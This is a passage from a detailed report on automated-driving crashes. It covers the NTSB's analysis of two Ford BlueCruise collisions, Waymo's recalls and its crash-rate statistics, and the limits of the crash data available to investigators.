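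| Seconds before impact | Lead vehicle in the log | Distance to the Elantra (m) | Impact speed if emergency braking had begun then (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right | 64 | 0 |
| 1.6 | None | 51 | 25 |
| 1.0 | None | 32 | 50 |
| 0.6 | None | 19 | 62 |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 13 | 67 |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which had already swerved into the centre lane. Two seconds before impact, the Genesis was farther away than the Elantra and off to one side, so it was no longer blocking the Ford's view. Yet the log lists the Genesis as the lead vehicle instead of the Elantra, which was nearer and in the Ford's own lane. If the software had recognised the Elantra at that point and braked fully, the Ford could have stopped about 6 metres short of it.

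The log lists no vehicle from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, then a stationary one at 0.4 seconds. By then, emergency braking could have reduced the car's speed by only about 5 mph. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the log doesn't show whether the car gave it.

The forward camera's software detected no threat during this time, and its self-checks found no blockage. But an image the camera captured one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres ahead, with what appears to be a person beside it. The car is recognisable even though the module saved the image at only 120 by 160 pixels. Recognising the person would probably not have triggered the brakes, because Ford's pedestrian detection worked only up to 50 mph.

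The NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from radar, because the camera software found no threat. Emergency braking relies on combined camera and radar data, so a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger it. The logged confidence of 0 doesn't show how close the software came to braking, because it was also 0 for the moving Genesis and when the log listed no vehicle.

### Why driver assistance discounts stopped cars

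Cruise control would not have slowed either car even if it had detected the obstacle. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, which Ford defines as those its sensors have never registered as moving. A car that brakes to a halt in view of the sensors does not count as stationary, because its earlier movement is evidence that it is a vehicle. An object that has not moved since the sensors first detected it could be a sign or part of a bridge. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph rule.

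Ford told the NTSB that it chose this rule because of false alarms and the danger of sudden, needless braking to traffic behind. As with the crossing trailer at Williston, the speed measured by radar does not distinguish a stopped car from a road sign. The system must therefore use the radar's estimate of direction to tell whether the object is in the approaching car's lane, which gets harder as speed rises.

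Suppose cruise control brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and the radar's estimate of direction is off by 1 degree. If the car needs a distance *d* to stop, an object at that distance appears shifted sideways by *d* × tan 1°. From 45 mph the car needs 67 metres, and the shift is 1.2 metres, about a third of a lane. From 72 mph it needs 173 metres, and the shift is 3 metres, enough to make a roadside sign appear to be in the car's lane or a stopped car appear to be outside it.

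A camera can resolve the doubt by recognising the object as a car, but at night it depends on headlights and on the other car's lights. According to Ford's manual, the system has limited ability to detect vehicles at night without tail lights. Lit tail lights do not show that a car has stopped, so the software has to estimate this from how fast the car's image grows. For a Ford at 72 mph, the image of a stopped car 150 metres ahead grows by about 2% in a tenth of a second, which is less than one pixel if the image is 30 pixels wide. Over a full second it grows by 27%, which is much easier to measure, but by then the Ford is 32 metres closer.

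Emergency braking has no such speed cut-off for vehicles, but Ford said it would not expect current camera and radar systems to respond in conditions like these, citing high speed, darkness, a stationary vehicle and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. It also said the rest of the industry shared its concern about false detections.

Ford's argument about distance is reasonable for gentle braking that has to begin far away, but less convincing for the last two seconds in Philadelphia. At 51 metres, a 1-degree error shifts an object's estimated position by only 0.9 metres, and at 32 metres by less than 0.6. By then the Elantra was close enough to locate within the lane, but the software still did not list it.

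Ford left the driver to handle any hazard that the system did not respond to because of the 65 mph rule or the emergency braking threshold, but the manual did not explain the rule.

### What the tests covered, and the new braking standard

The NTSB compared the crashes with the tests safety organisations were using when Ford built the cars, but did not test whether systems of this generation can detect a stopped car at night at highway speed. For a stopped vehicle ahead, NHTSA's rating programme tested collision warnings at up to 45 mph and automatic braking at up to 25 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, also tested braking at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP, a European rating programme, tested it at up to about 50 mph.

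The Mach-E did well in all three programmes. But at the same rate of braking, a car needs more than eight times as much distance to stop from 72 mph as from 25 mph. The board concluded that both crashes were probably outside the system's capabilities, and called its failure to respond "not unexpected".

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. As of March 2026, the compliance deadline for most vehicles was 1 September 2029. The standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph the brakes must activate, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car. The NTSB says these requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights.

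If the standard had applied to the Philadelphia car, it would have required the car to avoid the Elantra completely at the posted 45 mph. At 72 mph, it would only have required the car to start braking. In the board's example, a car that starts to brake 146 feet (about 45 metres) from a stationary vehicle can stop in time from 62 mph, but from 74 mph it hits the vehicle at about 39 mph. The board cites a study in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. The board still calls the benefit speculative, because the standard does not require a car at the higher speed to start braking that early.

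The standard would have exposed the weakness in Ford's system before the cars went on sale, and manufacturers have to meet it whether or not anyone can explain how their networks recognise a car. But its tests for vehicles ahead cover only a stopped vehicle, a slower one and one that brakes, not a trailer crossing the road, as at Williston and Delray Beach.

### The camera that watched the driver

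BlueCruise has a second computer vision system, which estimates where the driver is looking. It rated the driver as attentive during the last five seconds before each crash.

The system gives a first alert after the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds without a break. A glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds resets the timer. In San Antonio the driver's last five seconds went like this:

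| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, but each glance restarted the car's count of how long he had looked away. The car had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, after he had looked away for longer. The NTSB calculates from these records that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

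The eye-tracking apparently worked well, since it recorded each glance, but the rule for interpreting the glances was at fault. For its top ratings, Euro NCAP requires a system to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and to reset only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. By the board's figures, such a system would have identified the San Antonio driver as distracted.

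In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield throughout the five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

The investigators recreated the driver's position in a parked Mach-E, with a volunteer holding a phone at the top of the wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system classified him as looking at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object that blocks the view between the wheel and the windshield. The investigators found this weakness from the system's output, without analysing the network that tracked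 the driver's gaze.

The NTSB acknowledges that Ford's approach was still an improvement on relying only on steering-wheel torque, as Tesla did in the earlier crashes, and credits Ford with restricting hands-free driving to suitable highways. But it doubts, as it did after the Tesla crashes, that monitoring alone can keep drivers attentive. It cites an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW vehicles, which found that adding Level 2 systems to ordinary crash-avoidance features did not lower crash rates.

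### Speed and probable cause

The board found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond, because he was distracted and relied too much on BlueCruise. It listed two contributing factors: the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane.

In the Philadelphia crash, the board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was distracted and impaired by alcohol, with cannabis possibly worsening the impairment. It again linked the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise. The board did not list the failure to detect the Elantra as a contributing factor, even though Philadelphia was the only one of the two crashes in which it had direct evidence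 of a detection failure.

The speed-limiting feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, or use BlueCruise without it. In the 45 mph zone, the feature would have allowed at most 65 mph, so the NTSB infers that it was off.

That inference depends on the camera having read the work zone's signs. The car's map still listed the limit as 55 mph, so if the camera missed the signs, the feature could have been on and allowed 75 mph. The board considers this unlikely because the signs were clearly visible, but the car recorded neither the feature's status nor the limit it detected. If the camera missed the signs, the speeding was also partly a perception failure.

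The board asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers could switch it off. It also asked Ford to tighten the speed tolerance and improve its driver monitoring. It asked NHTSA to set requirements for such systems and for recording crash data.

### Why the software missed the Elantra

The log shows that the software did not list the Elantra as the lead vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, but not why, or whether the sensors had detected the car earlier. According to the NTSB, an entry of "no vehicle" means that the system detected none within 150 metres. But the Genesis was 71 metres ahead 1.8 seconds before impact, and it could not have left that range when the entry first appeared 0.2 seconds later. Either the system lost track of the Genesis as well, or the entry means only that no object qualified as the lead vehicle. In the second case, the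 software may have been tracking the Elantra as something else, such as a roadside object.

The camera network may have failed to recognise the Elantra because of the darkness, the car's slight angle or the person standing beside it. Ford could then add similar scenes to the training data, and an explanation of the network's output might show which feature mattered. But the network may have recognised the car, and the software may then have placed it outside the Ford's path. The road curved to the right, and the Elantra stood towards the left of its lane. In that case Ford would need to correct the position estimate, and retraining the network to recognise cars would not help.

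The software may also have discarded an early radar echo from the Elantra as clutter. Or it may have been slow to select a new lead vehicle after the Genesis moved aside, as the vehicle ahead of the Tesla did in Culver City. The Philadelphia log starts too late to show when the Genesis changed lanes or how long it had hidden the Elantra.

With the full sensor data, Ford could have replayed the approach and checked each stage of the software, but the module kept only the lead vehicle's data and six small images. Ford could still stage the scene on a test track at night, with and without a car swerving out of the way, and record every object the software tracks. If the software missed the parked car only when another car swerved, the fault would likely be in how it selects a new lead vehicle. If it missed the parked car every time, engineers could compare the camera and radar detections to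 find where the software lost it.

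## Waymo: errors without a driver and the fleet's overall record

Ford could let its software ignore some stopped cars because a driver was supposed to be watching. A Waymo robotaxi has no driver, so its software must handle whatever it encounters, helped only by remote staff who respond to its requests for guidance. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses Level 4 vehicles that combine cameras, radar and lidar.

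Waymo's crash rate is the best available evidence that a fleet can be safe even if nobody can explain its networks. But the company filed at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. Waymo owns all its cars, so a recall usually means that it updates the software or maps and reports to NHTSA, often after the update.

| Recall filed | Cars | What went wrong | Where the fault lay |
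|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Prediction |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Perception and map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates and chains | Perception or planning |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Prediction, which misled planning |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for flood water but did not stop | Planning |
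| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Perception, planning or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars drove in closed freeway lanes | Unclear |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off after losing sight of the officer who had stopped it | Keeping track of a signal |

### A towed truck, a pole and some gates

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with part of it sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were slow and hurt nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

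The software had mispredicted how the pickup would move. Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, as quoted in *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*. A vehicle normally moves in the direction it faces, but the pickup faced backwards and went where the tow truck pulled it. As at Tempe, the software might have made a better prediction by extending the measured movement in a straight line. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions but did not describe the change in its report.

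On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. According to The Robot Report, the poles along the alley stood at road level, with no kerb to set them apart. Waymo's perception software gives each object a "damage score", which presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do, so that the car need not brake for a plastic bag. The software gave the pole too low a score. The map also lacked the hard road edge that should have separated the pole from the drivable surface, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Within 16 days, Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added the missing edges to its maps.

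Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on Koopman's blog, considers how a low score for poles could have gone uncorrected through peer review, simulation and road testing. A possible explanation in the post is that the car could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and only pulling over exposed the error. If so, Waymo's cars could have passed thousands of poles without revealing the error. A list of the scores given to poles in recorded data would have revealed it without a crash, even if nobody knew why the scores were low.

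Collisions with gates and chains are harder to assign to one stage. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo attributed them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded. The public cannot tell how many collisions each fault caused. Waymo claimed only that its November 2024 software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

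### School buses

When a school bus in Texas flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began stopping for these buses but then driving on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to an interaction between an existing feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, released in August 2025. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove off to clear the road. Waymo lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company updated the software in November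 so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and did not suspend service.

On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

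In this case, the software first acted correctly, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. The record of the exchange is enough to identify that mistake, but it doesn't show why the software was uncertain about a bus with strobing red lights in clear daylight, or why one answer overrode what its sensors were still detecting.

NHTSA opened a query into the remedy on 9 November 2026, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, along with Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March. Waymo's account of the original cause was specific and plausible, but its cars kept passing school buses, so the violations may have had other causes too.

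### Flood water, closed lanes and a police officer

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The software responded too weakly to a hazard it had already detected, so better perception would not have helped. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

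That month, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the errors to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update addressed both possibilities. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, a sensible rule because it applies even when detection is uncertain.

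The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car enthusiasts' site's account of the next filings, reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported on 20 November that the company was still working on a remedy. Waymo said these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

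The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May. An officer directing traffic had signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies, passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo's software apparently stopped following the officer's signal once the officer was out of view. Like Uber's and Cruise's, it needed to retain information that was still relevant, regardless of its networks' output for the current image. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November.

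### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was driving north at 17 mph past a queue of oncoming cars. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car in the queue and ran across the road in front of that car. A large SUV, the next car in the queue, stood between her and the Waymo. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

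These details come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video. NHTSA had earlier described a double-parked SUV.

Nothing published so far suggests that the software failed to recognise the girl once she was visible. It is not yet clear whether 17 mph was too fast. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph, but less than 4 metres from 10 mph. The girl was running from the car's left and had almost cleared its front, so the car might have missed her if it had arrived even slightly later.

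The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 12 metres earlier. Gentle acceleration over that distance would take a car from 15 to 17 mph, so the recorded speed does not show that the Waymo broke the lower limit. NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" with children and a crossing guard nearby, which involves more than obeying the speed limit. The question concerns planning for people the sensors cannot yet see, so an explanation of what the network did see would not answer it.

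### The comparison with human drivers

These incidents don't show whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The IIHS compared the two using federal crash data from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 per million.

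That rate implies about 64 crashes. If crashes happen independently, chance could plausibly produce between 49 and 82 at the same underlying rate, so the 95% interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%. This interval treats the human rate as exact, but the reduction is much too large to be explained by chance.

Waymo claims larger reductions for more serious crashes. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures as 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. Such percentages are less certain for rarer crashes. For example, if Waymo had three serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 33, the reduction would be 91%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%.

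A sceptic of interpretability can build a strong case on these figures. Crash rates measure the whole system, including maps, braking rules and remote staff, and they include crashes caused by errors that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can collect them without examining the network's internals, just as a drug trial can show that a medicine works before anyone knows how. The human drivers these cars would replace cannot show their reasoning to an inspector either.

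There are several objections, of unequal weight.

The benchmark is the average across human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or on the phone. It is the right comparison for estimating whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, because those drivers are on the road. This comparison does not show that a Waymo car matches an attentive, sober driver, which is a fairer standard for judging an avoidable crash.

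Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Low speeds make crashes milder whoever is driving. Waymo also did not drive on freeways during the study period, so the result does not cover the roads where it later had problems. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though it had driven few miles there.

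A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, which is surprising for cars with lidar, but a taxi fleet may do more of its driving at night. Without mileage by time of day, the share cannot show that darkness makes the cars less safe.

Companies must report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo discloses voluntarily. Waymo's own studies passed peer review, but they relied on data it supplied, and Cruise's false report shows that a company's account can be unreliable. The IIHS left minor crashes out of its comparison because human drivers often don't report them. Because the IIHS is independent, its result is more convincing than Waymo's larger claims.

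Crash counts also include collisions that a company did not cause. In *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, Metzger (2026) describes a Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian when a human driver rear-ended it. Leaving such crashes out would improve Waymo's figures, but somebody would have to judge fault in every case, for human drivers too.

### How many miles prove that deaths are rare

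Deaths are too rare for the same method to work quickly. If they occur at random at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is e^(−*λN*). This drops to 5% when *λN* is about 3. So after *N* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

*λ* ≈ 3 / *N*.

US roads had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. A fleet needs 3 / (1.26 × 10⁻⁸), or about 240 million, miles without a death to bring the upper bound down to that level. If the human rate fell to 1.1, the requirement would rise to about 270 million miles.

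The 50 million miles in the IIHS study are far too few to tell whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers would average 0.63 deaths over that distance, so a fleet with the same death rate would have a 53% chance of recording none.

Waymo's record is not free of deaths either. Metzger counts three fatal collisions involving its cars by August 2026, none of them deemed Waymo's fault. The national rate includes every death on the road, whoever was to blame, so a comparison with it has to include these three. Each death raises the distance required:

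| Deaths in crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed to bring the 95% upper bound down to 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million |
| 1 | 380 million |
| 2 | 500 million |
| 3 | 620 million |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo. The national rate divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, so a death in a two-car crash counts only once. In the table, the same death counts in full against Waymo's fleet, even if another driver caused it. A benchmark that counted each death once for every vehicle involved would be higher, and so easier for Waymo to beat.

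A fleet of 4,488 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover 240 million miles in about a year and 620 million in two and a half years, so Waymo can collect enough miles. But even a fleet five times safer than human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 240 million miles, so one death would not prove it unsafe.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but Waymo cars running the same software release share its faults. Two cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes, and seven entered Bay Area construction zones on one day. A deadly fault could cause several deaths before Waymo stopped the fleet, so a long period without a death is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

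### Averages and updates

A low average death rate can hide a rare but dangerous situation. Suppose a fleet's death rate is one-fifth of the human average, except in one kind of scene that makes up one mile in 100,000, where it is a thousand times the human average. That scene raises the fleet's overall rate only from 20% to 21% of the human rate. No one would notice the increase in the statistics, and engineers couldn't tell from the average what the scene is.

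Updates cause a different problem, because older software drove the miles behind the average. Waymo could pool all the miles, assuming that no update makes the cars worse, but the August 2025 release made them worse around school buses. Restarting the count with each release avoids that assumption but leaves very little data. If 3,067 cars each drove 150 miles a day for two months on one release, they would cover about 28 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 11 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate.

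Most updates change only part of the software, so miles driven before an update are still partly informative. How informative depends on what changed and how it affects the rest of the software, which is hard to judge without some understanding of the system. Common crashes can provide an earlier warning. At the IIHS rate, 28 million miles would produce about 36 police-reportable crashes, enough to reveal a doubling of that rate.

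The school-bus fault caused no crashes. Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring. Because someone was counting illegal passes, its engineers could investigate a rise in them and identify the cause.

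## What investigators can learn from crash data, and what stays hidden

Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to one software release because it had the software, the sensor data and a record of what had changed. Outside investigators usually get only part of this, and the public gets less.

### Five routes to the facts

| Who investigates | What they can demand | Access to the car's data | What the public sees |
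|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Evidence, by subpoena if necessary | The car's recorders, often decoded by the manufacturer | Preliminary and final reports, plus a file of evidence |
| NHTSA | Answers, documents and recalls from manufacturers | Whatever it asks the manufacturer for | Case summaries, request letters and redacted answers |
| Police | The car and phones, by warrant | The airbag recorder, but little about automation without help | Crash reports and evidence at a criminal trial |
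| Civil court | Documents and testimony from both sides | What the other side hands over and what experts can extract | Trial evidence, unless the parties settle or a judge seals it |
| Manufacturer | Cooperation from its own staff | Everything the car kept or uploaded | Whatever it chooses to release |

The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it investigates only significant events on the roads, according to its letter to Ford (NTSB, 2026). It normally makes the manufacturer a party to the investigation. This gives the board access to engineers who understand the system, but it also means the company helps investigate its own product. Parties may not release evidence on their own, and in 2018 the board removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation for doing so.

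NTSB investigations are thorough but slow. Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* gives the usual timetable as 30 days for a preliminary report and 12 to 24 months for a probable cause. The report on the two Ford BlueCruise crashes took about 25 months. Subpoenas do not always produce the data investigators want. In the San Antonio case, the NTSB sent Google several subpoena requests about the driver's second phone number and had received no data by the time it published its report.

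NHTSA looks mainly for defects that affect many cars, but it also sends teams to individual crashes. Since 2016 it has opened nearly 50 of these special investigations into Tesla crashes thought to involve driver assistance, crashes that killed about two dozen people, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*.

Police arrive first and secure the evidence, but they may misread it. After a Tesla crashed and burned near Houston in April 2021, local police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. The owner's security cameras had filmed him getting into that seat, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021). The NTSB later concluded from the car's recorder data and damage to the steering wheel that both front seats were occupied when the car crashed.

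A civil lawsuit lets the victims' lawyers demand internal documents and question engineers under oath. But most cases settle, and the evidence may then stay private. The manufacturer has the best access to the evidence and the strongest reason to present the facts favourably, as Cruise's inquiry into its own robotaxi showed.

### What a car records

Most cars have an event data recorder, a small memory in the module that controls the airbags. US law does not require one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 passenger cars have the capability. If a car has one, a federal rule, Part 563, requires it to record data including speed, braking and the position of the accelerator or throttle. The rule does not cover data from driver assistance systems.

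NHTSA's rule on event data recorders used to require five seconds of data before a crash, sampled twice a second, so a car at 72 mph would travel 16 metres between samples. In December 2024, NHTSA amended the rule to require 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which reduces the gap to about 3 metres. The amendment did not add any requirement to record data on automation.

Everything else depends on the manufacturer. The two Fords show how much this can vary even within one model.

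| Source of data | What it is designed to keep | What it kept of the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | 5 seconds of speed, pedal and steering data | Both crashes |
| Driver-monitoring module | 5 seconds of gaze data before impact and one image of the driver | Both crashes |
| BlueCruise module | 2 seconds of data on the lead vehicle before impact and six small images of the road | Philadelphia only |
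| First telemetry programme | Driving data once a second on approved highways | San Antonio, up to 5.5 minutes before impact |
| Second telemetry programme | Changes in gaze and alerts | Both trips, up to 6 and 23 seconds before impact |

Telemetry is data that a car sends to its manufacturer over a wireless network. The second programme showed that both drivers were alerted to look at the road in the half-minute before they crashed. Investigators were lucky to have this evidence, because Ford runs the programme on only a limited number of randomly selected cars, and owners can opt out.

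The stored images also give investigators more detail about the driver than about what the car could see. The driver-monitoring module in San Antonio saved its image at 1,280 by 963 pixels, which is 64 times as many pixels as in the 120-by-160 image of the road that the BlueCruise module saved in Philadelphia.

Police could read the airbag modules themselves. Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the data from the other two modules, using a supplier's tool for the driver-monitoring module. The NTSB says that without this help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

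None of these records contains the full-resolution sensor data, the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output), or the network itself. A version number identifies the software but doesn't let anyone outside the company run it.

### Running the network again

If investigators had the right data, they could run the same network on the same input and watch it make the same mistake. They would not need a recording of its activations, because the network would compute them again. A replay needs four things:

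- The exact software, including the trained parameters, the map and the calibration of each sensor.
- The sensor data as the network received it, with accurate timestamps. A compressed video may have lost the faint detail that affected the output.
- The software's memory at the start of the recording. Tracking depends on earlier images, so the recording must include this memory or begin early enough for the software to rebuild it.
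- The car's own computer, or a close copy. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. This rarely matters, but it can push a detection over or under a threshold.

Investigators should then compare the replay with the log. In Philadelphia, for example, a valid replay would list no lead vehicle between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before impact. If it listed the parked Elantra throughout, either the replay was faulty or the car lost the detection after the network produced it.

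If a replay matches the log, engineers can use it for experiments. They could brighten the image, remove the person beside the car or feed in the radar data alone, and see which change makes the car appear in the object list. But once the software brakes or steers differently than it did before the crash, the recorded images no longer show what the cameras would have captured, so engineers need a simulator to work out what would have happened next.

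Suppose a car has eight cameras, each producing 30 images a second, with 1.2 million pixels per image and 1.5 bytes per pixel. It would have to store 432 megabytes a second, or about 8.6 gigabytes for the last 20 seconds, which would fit on a cheap memory card. Just one of those images has ten times as many pixels as the six images saved by the Philadelphia module combined.

Saving the data is harder than finding room for it. If the car holds the last 20 seconds in temporary memory and saves them only after a crash, it needs power for another 17 seconds to write them at 500 megabytes a second. A power failure like the one Ford suspected in San Antonio would lose the recording. Saving continuously avoids this problem but wears out the memory. Longer recordings also raise privacy concerns because the cameras record bystanders.

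Manufacturers treat their software as a trade secret, which limits what outside investigators can test. Uber ran the sensor data from the Tempe crash through later software and reported the result, but nobody outside the company could repeat the test from the published record. An investigator could choose the experiments and supervise a replay of the data at the manufacturer's premises, so the company would not have to hand over its network.

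### Katy: the accelerator

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where drivers have to turn right. It went straight and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The sheriff's office said the driver had been using "an automated driving assistance system" (6abc, *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into house, woman killed*, 2026).

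Four days after the crash, Tesla said its data showed that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down and holding it there until the collision. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), supports Tesla's main claim that the driver had engaged FSD but then pressed the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. McClenagan (2026), in *Preliminary NTSB findings*, reports that the NTSB's findings agreed with those of county law enforcement.

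The first reports were therefore true but incomplete. FSD had been on, though the evidence so far gives no reason to blame the crash on perception. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

Covering Katy's *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* describes the board's finding as independent confirmation. The finding is independent of Tesla's statement, but both rely on data from the same car, and Tesla is a party to the investigation. A false account would still be hard to maintain, because the accelerator is one of the few things that event data recorders have to log, and a security camera filmed the car's path.

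The preliminary report does not state when the driver pressed the accelerator or whether the software had recognised that the road was ending. It also does not address whether a car should accelerate when the pedal is fully pressed but a house is straight ahead. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the missing file

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. This account comes from 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek article.

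The Washington Post reported after the trial that the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" within minutes of the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have it. An outside expert, known online as greentheonly, recovered the copy from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla then found the file on its servers and denied deliberately hiding it.

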